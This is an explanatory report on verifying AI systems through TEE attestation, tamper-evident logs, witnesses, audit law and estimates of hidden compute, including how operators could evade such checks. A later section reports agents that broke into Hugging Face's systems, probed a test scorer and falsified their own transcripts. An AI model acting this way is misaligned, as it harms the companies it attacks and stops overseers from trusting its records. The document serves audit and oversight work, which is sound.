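To confirm that the audited model produced a particular answer, a customer needs a separate record for that answer. Step 5 of the audit procedure, Laminator's inference program and a workload certificate for an output would each provide one. If the model hash in that record matches the one in the audit record, the customer knows that the audited model produced the answer. The match does not show which model produced answers that came without a record.

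Proof-of-Guardrail does not identify the agent, because it keeps the agent private. A developer could therefore change the agent's instructions, and later records would still pass verification.

The procedure that Schnabl and colleagues propose lets a developer submit a quantised model for the audit and serve the full one, and the record from step 1 shows that the quantised model came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit of the smaller model a valid approximation. In their own tests, however, the quantised model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU and the full model, running on a GPU, scored 58.9 per cent. Under the hypothetical 55 per cent limit, the developer would pass the audit while serving customers a model that exceeds the limit.

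Quantisation may not explain the whole difference, because the full model also ran with a different context size (the amount of text it can process at once). A separate comparison found little difference between the 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Even so, a regulator should not accept an approximation for a model that scores near the limit.

### The case for signing results anyway

Proponents can concede all of this and still claim that signed results remove one kind of dishonesty, false reports of what a developer ran, at modest cost and without exposing either side's secrets. The records would also reveal honest mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues mention mixed-up audit results and the accidental release of the wrong version of a model.

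Whether the cost is modest depends on the comparison:

| Prototype | Hardware | Extra time or cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Intel SGX | About 2% or less for data, training and accuracy records; 39% to 3,955% for a single answer | The same work in a TEE without the records |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Under 11% for common operations; 60% to 74% for two tasks with data read from disk | The same work in a TEE without the records |
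| Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon Nitro, no GPU | About 48 times the cost per token | The full model on an ordinary GPU |
| Jin and colleagues | Amazon Nitro | 25% to 38% more time; 18.5 times the hourly price | An ordinary server |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the TEE. Chantasantitam and colleagues give about 38 and 43 per cent for data read from disk, but those percentages are the extra time as a share of the new total. One of their tasks went from 332 minutes to 577, an increase of 74 per cent over the original time.

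The largest percentage overheads matter less than they appear to. Duddu and colleagues took about 30 milliseconds to sign a single answer, which is a large overhead only for a tiny model that answers in less than a millisecond. Jin and colleagues needed about 98 milliseconds for an agent that took two or three seconds to reply.

The factor of 48 also matters little for an audit. At the prototype's price of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), a benchmark that needs 500 answers of 40 tokens each would cost $1.16 and take about three hours. But a service that generates a billion tokens a day would pay $58,000 a day instead of $1,200. The overhead is therefore a problem for signing the answers sent to customers, who need signed answers to detect a swapped model. GPUs with their own TEE should remove most of this overhead, and Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to about five times.

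Researchers have also had to engineer a new protocol for each kind of audit. *Cove*, an open-source framework, offers reusable parts for audits that involve several parties, and its developers have demonstrated a confidential benchmark on Intel TDX.

Protecting secrets is a stronger reason to use a TEE than cost is. Without one, the developer has to show the auditor its model, the auditor has to show the developer its questions, or both have to trust a third party. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

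A developer might still worry that the auditor's secret test would leak the model's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to pass or fail, a single bit of information, and letting the test query the model without reading its weights. The developer could also ask to inspect the test, but that would make it easier for the developer to cheat.

Running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers would let each party choose which signature to trust. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, each TEE would also hold the model and the audit questions, so an attacker could steal both by breaking any one of them.

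Secrecy also makes a poor benchmark harder to notice. If only the auditor and the regulator have seen the questions, outside researchers cannot point out that the questions are too easy or fail to test for the danger. The auditor could publish each set of questions after retiring it, and anyone could then hash the set and check that the result matches the signed record.

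## What a tamper-evident log proves

Schnabl and colleagues publish audit scores in a tamper-evident log, and Apple and Meta do the same with the hashes of their software. An operator could also log every job its machines run, so that a regulator could check in October what ran in March. If the operator then says that the log is intact, it could mean any of four things:

| Property | Meaning | What cryptography contributes |
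|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered an entry since it went into the log | Detects any change, if an outsider holds an earlier hash of the log |
| Same for every reader | Regulators, customers and auditors all see the same log | Detects different versions, if readers or outside witnesses compare hashes |
| No missing entries | Every event that should have an entry has one | Helps, by protecting counts and regular entries that reveal gaps |
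| True | Each entry describes what happened | Nothing, because a false entry has a valid hash too |

A log can be unaltered and identical for every reader but still omit half of the events and misdescribe the rest.

### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Like a TPM's extend rule, it computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. In the toy version of that rule, the entries 12, 45 and 78 gave a final hash of 30, and changing the 45 to 46 changed the final hash to 33.

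However, the operator can recalculate the whole chain and present 33 as the correct hash. The regulator will notice only if it received the original hash, 30, before the change. If the operator sends its latest hash once a day, it can rewrite today's entries until it sends tonight's hash.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Without the 78, the log ends at 81, which is the correct hash for the two entries that remain. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, covers records of who accessed a data source. It warns that a shortened set of records still passes its own checks, so an auditor needs a figure from outside the set to detect the cut.

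Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million entries, an auditor has to recompute almost the entire chain. Even if the chain contains only a 32-byte hash of each entry, the auditor needs about 32 megabytes of data.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The logging program hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give these rules:

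hash of an entry = H(0 || entry)

hash of a pair = H(1 || left hash || right hash)

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. A log with seven entries has this tree, in which h34, for example, is the hash of h3 and h4:

```
                root
             /        \
        h1234          h567
        /   \          /  \
     h12     h34     h56   h7
     / \     / \     / \
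   h1   h2 h3   h4 h5   h6
```

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to confirm that entry 4 is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of h3, h12 and h567. The auditor then works upwards:

1. Hash entry 4 to get h4.
2. Combine h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 and h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 and h567, and compare the result with the root.

The auditor never sees the other six entries. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 20 hashes are enough for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

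A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. Once the log has seven, the operator sends h567, and the auditor hashes the two values together and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2, it would have no practical way to find a value that made the comparison succeed. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

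### Two versions of one log

An operator could keep two logs that are identical up to entry 500, then show customers a job that it leaves out of the regulator's version. Both groups would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each version is a sound log in itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods fail against this trick, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

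Readers can catch a cheating operator by comparing the roots they received. The operator signs each root together with the number of entries, so two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that it signed two versions of the log. Laurie and colleagues call such comparisons "gossip" but do not specify how to make them. The comparisons depend on readers contacting each other, and a regulator may never hear from an operator's customers.

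Newer systems use witnesses, outside organisations that check a log as it grows. As Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains, witnesses verify that operators only add to their logs, and together they guard against split views. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The operator sends each witness its new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and signs the new root.
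3. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

A witness does not need to read or store the entries, so running one is cheap. Slides from a 2024 cryptography conference, published by IACR, the field's research association, recommend requiring signatures from M out of N witnesses. The choice of M matters. With five witnesses and two required signatures, the operator could show one version to two witnesses and the other version to another two, and all four would sign in good faith. With three required signatures, at least one witness would have to sign both versions, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general:

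witnesses that must cheat ≥ 2M − N

If readers required four of the five signatures, three witnesses would have to cheat, but readers could not accept any new root while two witnesses were offline.

The witnesses also have to be independent of the operator. Transparency.dev lists several witnesses that a team at Google runs, some only for testing. Google's production witnesses may suit many logs, but an auditor investigating Google's AI work should not count them towards M.

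### Why Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency is the best working precedent for public logs. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. If a certificate authority mistakenly gives an impostor a certificate for a bank's address, the bank's customers cannot tell the impostor's site from the real one. Under Certificate Transparency, the authority submits each certificate to a public log, which returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. Browsers can reject certificates that come without this promise. The 2021 specification by Laurie and colleagues is experimental and revises an earlier version already in use.

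A certificate's presence in the logs does not show that it is genuine, so the bank has to watch them for certificates it did not order. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) likewise describes such logs as a way to detect problems so that users can respond. According to Laurie and colleagues, an impostor can use a bad certificate for up to twice the promised delay before anyone can find it in the log. With a delay of 24 hours, that would be two days.

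Certificate Transparency is a good model for logging an AI service's answers to customers, but a poor one for logging a developer's internal work. Certificate authorities have reason to log every certificate because an unlogged one is of little use if browsers reject it, and because website owners, such as banks, know which certificates they ordered. An AI service for the public could have similar checks, since customers' apps could reject answers without proof of logging and customers know what they asked. But nobody outside the company is waiting for the result of an internal training run or knows that the log should mention it.

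In Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities produce the entries, and a different organisation may run the log. In the newer logs that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes, one party does both, and stronger protection against split views helps compensate for that. An AI company that logged its own jobs would also do both, so it would need outside witnesses more than a certificate log does.

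### The general standard, SCITT

The IETF has generalised the approach under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a "transparency service" that accepts signed statements about any product, such as a test result or an audit report. The service checks the signature, applies a published policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. The log must be append-only, show everyone the same entries in the same order, and hold enough information for an auditor to repeat the service's checks.

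An operator can register only the hash of a sensitive document. This keeps the content private, but if the operator later destroys the document, the log shows only that something with that hash existed.

Birkholz and colleagues are frank about what registration leaves open:

- It proves only that the issuer made the statement, which may be false.
- Issuers can register some statements and withhold others. A developer could run five safety tests and register the best result.
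- The order of the log need not match the order in which issuers signed their statements. If a developer approved a release in May and tested it in June, it could register the test first.

Relying parties are advised to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. This works when the relying party is expecting the statement, but it does not help a regulator who does not know about the other four tests.

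The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of an internet standard. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that a standard interface for these services was awaiting publication and that one receipt format was due before the IETF's steering group on 17 December. It also listed 39 related drafts, about half of them on records of AI systems or agents. Most are proposals by individuals that the working group has not adopted. A regulator could already require a SCITT log, but would have to define what an AI operator's entries must contain.

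### Finding missing entries

Numbered entries reveal some omissions. If entry 4,117 follows entry 4,115, entry 4,116 is missing. But if a program never logs an event, the next event gets the next number and leaves no gap. The counter therefore has to advance even when the operator suppresses the entry, which is why Baker and colleagues want chips to keep their own protected count.

A heartbeat is an entry that a program writes at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing to report. With one heartbeat a minute, a full day's log should contain 1,440. If it contains only 1,395, the regulator knows that 45 minutes are unaccounted for. Without heartbeats, those minutes would look like a quiet period. A crash or a hidden job could have caused the gap, and the regulator can't tell which from the log. A regulator that tolerated up to an hour of gaps a day would let the operator hide work in about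 4 per cent of its machine time.

An operator might try to fill the gap with heartbeats written in advance or afterward. The operator can't write a heartbeat in advance if it must include an outsider's latest nonce, and can't add one afterward if a witness has promptly signed the root. Even genuine heartbeats show only that the logging program was running, and the program could still have ignored some jobs.

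*Disclosure Evidence* concludes that hash chains reveal nothing about records that nobody created, so completeness requires a second account from another party. Its example is a gateway that issues a receipt whenever someone reads from a data source through it. If the source counts 10,000 reads in an hour and the gateway has 9,940 receipts, at least 60 reads went unrecorded. The totals would match if the gateway also issued 60 false receipts, so the auditor should compare individual reads where possible.

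The IETF draft also explains how this comparison can fail. The same company often runs both the gateway and the source, so it can suppress the source's count. A reset counter could hide activity, so the procedure has to treat a reset as a failure. The gateway's operator also writes the rules for matching reads to receipts, and could exclude some reads. The draft's remedy is to make the rules and exclusions visible, which helps only if somebody examines them.

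All of these methods protect a log poorly at the moment of writing, because until outsiders hold a root that covers an entry, the operator can leave the entry out or write something false. After that, the operator can't change it unnoticed.

### A false entry that passes every check

Suppose a rule permits only model A. At 14:00:00 a server answers a customer with model B, which is cheaper. A second later, the operator's logging program writes entry 48,213, "model A answered", and adds the hash of the answer. By 14:01 three of five witnesses have signed a root that covers the entry. Six months later, an auditor examines the log:

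| Check | Result | Why the false entry passes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's signature | Valid | The operator did sign it |
| Inclusion proof | Valid | The entry is in the log |
| Consistency proofs | Valid | Nobody has changed it since |
| Witness signatures | Valid | All readers see the same false entry |
| Sequence numbers and heartbeats | Complete | The program skipped nothing |
| Customer's copy of the answer | Matches the hash | The customer did receive this answer |

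If an entry was false when it was logged, no check of the log itself would reveal that. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks that the log's operator is behaving correctly from the check that the entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people often do only some of these checks and believe they have verified the log.

Sokolov compares records like these to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

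The log is still useful to the auditor. If an employee later produces evidence that the server was running model B, the operator can't replace the entry or deny that it read "model A". Birkholz and colleagues similarly claim that transparency doesn't stop issuers from being dishonest but does hold them accountable. How much this deters an operator depends on how likely such evidence is to emerge.

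### Running the logging program in a TEE

A TEE can supply part of what the flight recorder has. Gloria Z suggests that attested software could record metadata and the computing resources used for each model run, and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. The operator could no longer edit this software to write "model A" every time without changing its measurement. If the same program also loads the model and hashes the weights, the operator would have to defeat the hardware or exploit a flaw in the program to produce the false entry.

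As with output binding, this protection fails if the logging program relies on unmeasured software for its information. If an unmeasured server supplies the record of which model answered, the operator can alter the server and obtain a valid hardware signature on a false entry. Gloria Z also mentions declarations that overstate how much computation a job used. If the logging program takes that figure from the operator's scheduling software, the operator could inflate it and use the difference for something else.

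The operator still controls the machine's power, disk and network. It cannot forge an entry from the TEE, but it can block one from reaching the log. To prevent this, the program could hold back each answer until it receives a receipt for the entry, so that blocking the entry would also block the answer. This would delay every answer. For a long training run, the program could instead require a receipt before continuing past each checkpoint.

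An operator could also erase today's entries by restarting the logging program from yesterday's saved copy of the log. The approved program might accept the old copy, since it was genuine yesterday. Witnesses who had signed today's root would refuse to sign a new root that did not extend it, so even an attested logging program needs witnesses. Neither the witnesses nor the TEE would reveal a job that the operator ran on a machine without the logging program.

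## How auditors and regulators use audit trails

An audit trail is a set of records that an outsider can later use to work out what a company's systems did and who was responsible. Signed hardware records and tamper-evident logs can form part of one, but most of it consists of server logs, transcripts of what AI agents did, test results, and minutes of the meeting at which managers approved a release. Auditors and regulators use these records to reconstruct incidents, assign responsibility, check that a company is still complying, and deter it from cheating, though a chip's signature helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

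### When an honest log is enough

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need to know which model ran, what instructions it had, which tools it used and in what order. The operator usually wants to know this too, so a complete, accurately timestamped log provides most of what investigators need. Signing a log cannot recover tool calls that were never recorded in it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Investigators would mainly try to determine what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, which measurements of firmware or weights cannot show.

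Assigning responsibility is harder because the parties have reason to blame each other. A developer may say its customer switched off the safety filter, while the customer says the developer shipped the model without one. If each company signs its own log entries with an ordinary key, neither can later deny what it wrote. Hardware evidence is useful when the dispute is about what a machine was running and the machine's owner would gain by lying.

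The case for hardware evidence is strongest when an auditor wants to check continuing compliance, such as whether customers in June still get the model that the auditor tested in January. A company that had replaced the model might still say it hadn't, and a signed record depends less on the company's word.

Hardware signatures also help deter cheating that would show up in a record, because they make it harder to hide. For work that the operator keeps out of the records, deterrence has to come from measures that don't depend on special hardware, such as penalties for false statements and protection for employees who report misconduct.

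### What the law requires in late 2026

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315, is the most demanding AI audit law in the United States. It requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws, which are otherwise similar, have no such requirement.

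The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to publish and follow a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to showing that a company's processes work as intended. But the developer writes the framework, so the audit can be only as specific as the developer's commitments. If the developer commits to always giving customers the tested model, the auditor can check that specific commitment, and a signed record would be relevant evidence.

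The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These limits are understandable for trade secrets, but they could mean that only the developer being audited keeps the material an auditor needs to reassess an old signed record.

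The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the audit provisions do not list any operating logs the developer must keep. An auditor in 2029 could therefore ask for a server's logs from the previous March and learn that the developer deletes them after 30 days. The auditor could criticise this in the report, which must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, but could not recover the logs.

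Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires suppliers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet. Six months is also short for an investigation. A regulator who asked in October about an answer from March could find that the operator had lawfully deleted the log after six months.

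The European Commission can investigate general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could use these powers to ask for signed records if a developer had any.

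A California law enacted in September 2026 requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit covered by the law. They may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and they must include a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. This attestation is a person's word, backed by the threat of removal from the registry. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

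None of these audit and record-keeping rules requires hardware attestation. The Illinois audit provisions and the EU articles don't specify the technical form of the evidence, and the summary of the California law covers auditors' conduct rather than the evidence they examine. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to produce signed records. An auditor who wants signed records has to persuade the company to provide them or argue that the audit can't be done properly without them.

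### How much evidence is enough?

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), proposed in 2026, are a scale of how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. A higher level means longer and deeper access, and rules out more ways the auditor could be wrong.

| Level | Duration | Typical evidence | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through a programming interface, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models |
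| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of how computing power was allocated, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware |
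| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | New methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The word "attestation" means different things at the two ends of this scale. At AAL-1, the company attests to how it trained its models, and the auditor largely believes it. Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, which is meant for situations such as a treaty between the United States and China, where a well-resourced party might use any opportunity to cheat.

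Even at that level, the auditors check more than signatures. They interview staff at short notice, offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power, cut open sample chips to look for tampering, and attack the verification system to test its security.

Auditors can make some of the same checks below AAL-4 by other means. At AAL-2, they confirm that customers get the audited model by comparing statistical patterns in its outputs. This is less exact than comparing hashes, but it needs no cooperation from a chip maker. At AAL-3, a certificate loses its status automatically if something important about the system changes. A new weights hash in a signed record would be a convenient trigger, provided someone had decided in advance which changes matter.

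The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. An Illinois audit might reach AAL-2, because the auditor has a right to the necessary materials, but an annual visit would not provide the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires.

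AAL-4 is infeasible today, by the proposal's own account, and AAL-3 is at least very difficult. With early investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Three technical problems stand in the way:

- **Completeness.** Auditors need to know that the company hasn't withheld anything important. Small actions can have large consequences, such as disabling a safety feature or carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.
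- **Continuous monitoring.** An audit can go out of date in moments when a company changes a setting. Auditors could work inside the company permanently, or receive a small, agreed stream of data through a device that lets nothing back in.
- **Secrecy.** The information that would convince an auditor is often what the company most needs to protect. The UK AI Security Institute's pilot of confidential tests with Anthropic used only small models that were not in commercial use.

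Signed records help with continuous monitoring and secrecy, but contribute much less to completeness.

### A real review of records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation is a useful test of what an audit trail can do because the reviewers had unusually rich records and were frank about the records' weaknesses.

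All the records METR reviewed came from OpenAI. One set was a copy of 1.2 million entries from a part of OpenAI's software storage that the agents had turned into a message board. These entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other set was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning each model wrote before acting. METR could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

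METR concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, rather than to steal the answers. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The records were enough to reconstruct events and largely identify which models took part, without a chip's signature.

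METR also tested whether its records were complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, it believed its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it would have had to remove matching items from each to mislead METR.

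The visits improved the evidence. For the first two, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some METR already had. METR says it substantially revised its report as a result. On the third visit, it also discovered that a word it had thought referred to a project phase was an agent's name. A signature on the messages would have confirmed that they contained the word without showing what it meant.

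### What METR could not check

Some agents, believing that the scorer would read their transcripts, tampered with them by making them show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, and expects the true share to be somewhat higher. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

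In this case, software altered the record of its own actions, apparently without the knowledge of the operator who had deliberately started it. Earlier sections treated the operator as the party who might falsify a record, and most attestation schemes ignore the possibility that the software might do so. A measurement at start-up would have been correct, because the tampering came later.

Better logging would have resolved some of METR's doubts but not others. The table covers a hypothetical case in which OpenAI sent hashes of its transcripts and of the board's entries to outside witnesses every few minutes.

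| What METR could not fully check | Would witnessed hashes have helped? |
|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts. It said it had not, and METR saw no sign of it | Yes, for anything already hashed |
| Whether agents had edited the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July | Yes, for edits made after the hashing |
| When each action took place. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times | Partly. The hashes would place each action within a few minutes |
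| Whether a command shown in a transcript was the one that ran | No. The hash would cover the false version |
| What agents did before a reset erased part of their transcripts | Only if the log also kept a copy of the erased part |
| Whether METR's own analysis was right | No |

The last row matters because even perfectly preserved records would have needed someone to read them. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The copies made mistakes, including one that missed a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR says it could not rule out that the model lied.

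OpenAI also decided what METR could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the start as 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The review excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

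OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and editing decisions. It took no payment apart from the credits. The review had fairly deep access to records but far less freedom than AAL-3 requires, because an AAL-3 auditor can examine any area of concern.

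### Do signed records help auditors or mislead them?

Supporters of signed records can point out that auditors today often rely on a company's word. For example, OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted was plausible, but METR had no independent way to confirm it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes another example from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which the company's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. If any of those answers concerned which model METR was testing, a signed record could have let METR check them instead of relying on OpenAI's word.

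Signed records might also allow access that a company would otherwise refuse. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. A program inside a TEE could have counted how often something occurred in the full transcripts and published only the signed total. Outsiders could then check that total without seeing the transcripts, though this would not replace reading them.

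The opposing worry is that a signature makes a narrow finding look broad. An accurate audit of one system can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company, because companies run many models besides their best-known product, including internal versions with fewer restrictions. Auditors also tend to examine whatever is easiest to check, and signed records strengthen that tendency. Checking a record takes a fraction of a second and gives a definite answer, while an interview about why managers overruled a safety team takes hours and may not give one.

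Some evidence already suggests that a check can pass while a serious problem goes undetected. Several of the flaws consultants found in WhatsApp's servers would have left the signed records looking normal, and a hash of one of METR's spoofed transcripts would also have matched.

In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers made a related complaint about METR's review itself. One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI controlled access and redactions, and that OpenAI gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without facing real scrutiny. Another objected to the narrow scope and to the use of a model that had taken part in the incident. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited METR back to see more, and that the report was much better than having only the company's own account.

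The critics are right that "independent" was too strong a word for the arrangement, and METR's own list of limits supports them. But dismissing the report goes too far, because METR published those limits, and readers can use them to judge how far to trust each finding. The word "attested" could mislead readers in the same way, and they would be less likely to catch the error. Readers can understand that OpenAI chose the dates, but few will know to ask whether a measurement covered the system prompt.

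It is hard to say whether signed records would replace interviews and inspections, because no AI law requires such records yet. But there are incentives to make that substitution. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The payment may not depend on the result, but a developer could still prefer an auditor who accepts cheap evidence and asks few questions. A regulator short of money might also be tempted to rely on the records.

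The Illinois law offers some protection, because the auditor's report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. An auditor who relied on signed records could state there which machines produced them, what the measurements covered and who set the policy. This would be much more informative than a statement that all records passed, because if only 1,000 of a company's 1,250 servers take part in the scheme, every record can pass while a fifth of the servers remain unexamined.

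## Computation that no record mentions

An auditor could receive a valid signed record from every server an operator has declared and still miss an entire training run. Premise 5 requires the records to cover all relevant computation, but each record covers a single deployment, meaning one confidential virtual machine and its attached GPUs.

Computation missing from the record can run on the same physical machine as the approved workload. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine that runs a different model or skips the monitoring. The hardware isolates the two virtual machines, so the approved one's record contains no trace of the other.

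Work can also run on servers in the same building that send no records, or at a site the auditor doesn't know about. In 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are subject to US export controls. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that the machines had originally gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia.

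No auditor can show that hidden computation is exactly zero. Gloria Z therefore defines completeness as an upper bound on the computation missing from an operator's declarations.

### What 1 per cent of a data centre can do

Gloria Z's example is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The operator leaves 1 per cent of this capacity out of its records. A treaty proposed by MIRI has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations, and the hidden share would reach it as follows:

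whole data centre: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second

hidden share: 1% of 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

time needed: 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. Both figures assume that the GPUs always work at full speed, which real training runs don't achieve. The general formula is:

days = threshold ÷ (GPUs × speed × hidden share × utilisation × 86,400)

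| Hidden share | Days at full use | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,157 | 2,894 |
| 1% | 116 | 289 |
| 5% | 23 | 58 |
| 10% | 12 | 29 |

To rule out 10²⁴ hidden operations in a year on 10,000 GPUs at full use, the auditor would have to show that less than about 0.3 per cent of the computation was hidden. With 100,000 GPUs, the limit would be about 0.03 per cent. With 10,000 GPUs, gaps totalling an hour a day in every machine's log could hide 10²⁴ operations in 28 days.

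The threshold matters just as much. The hidden 1 per cent would take more than three years to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and almost 32 years to reach the 10²⁶ in the Illinois law. A domestic regulator concerned only with the largest training runs can therefore tolerate a gap that would make a strict treaty ineffective. But a developer could break a rule about which model customers get with a single unrecorded server.

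The same 1 per cent could be 100 GPUs running full time or all 10,000 running for about 14 minutes a day. An inspector might find 100 undeclared GPUs by walking around the building, but finding the 14 minutes requires an account of what every GPU did throughout the day.

### How ready the remedies are

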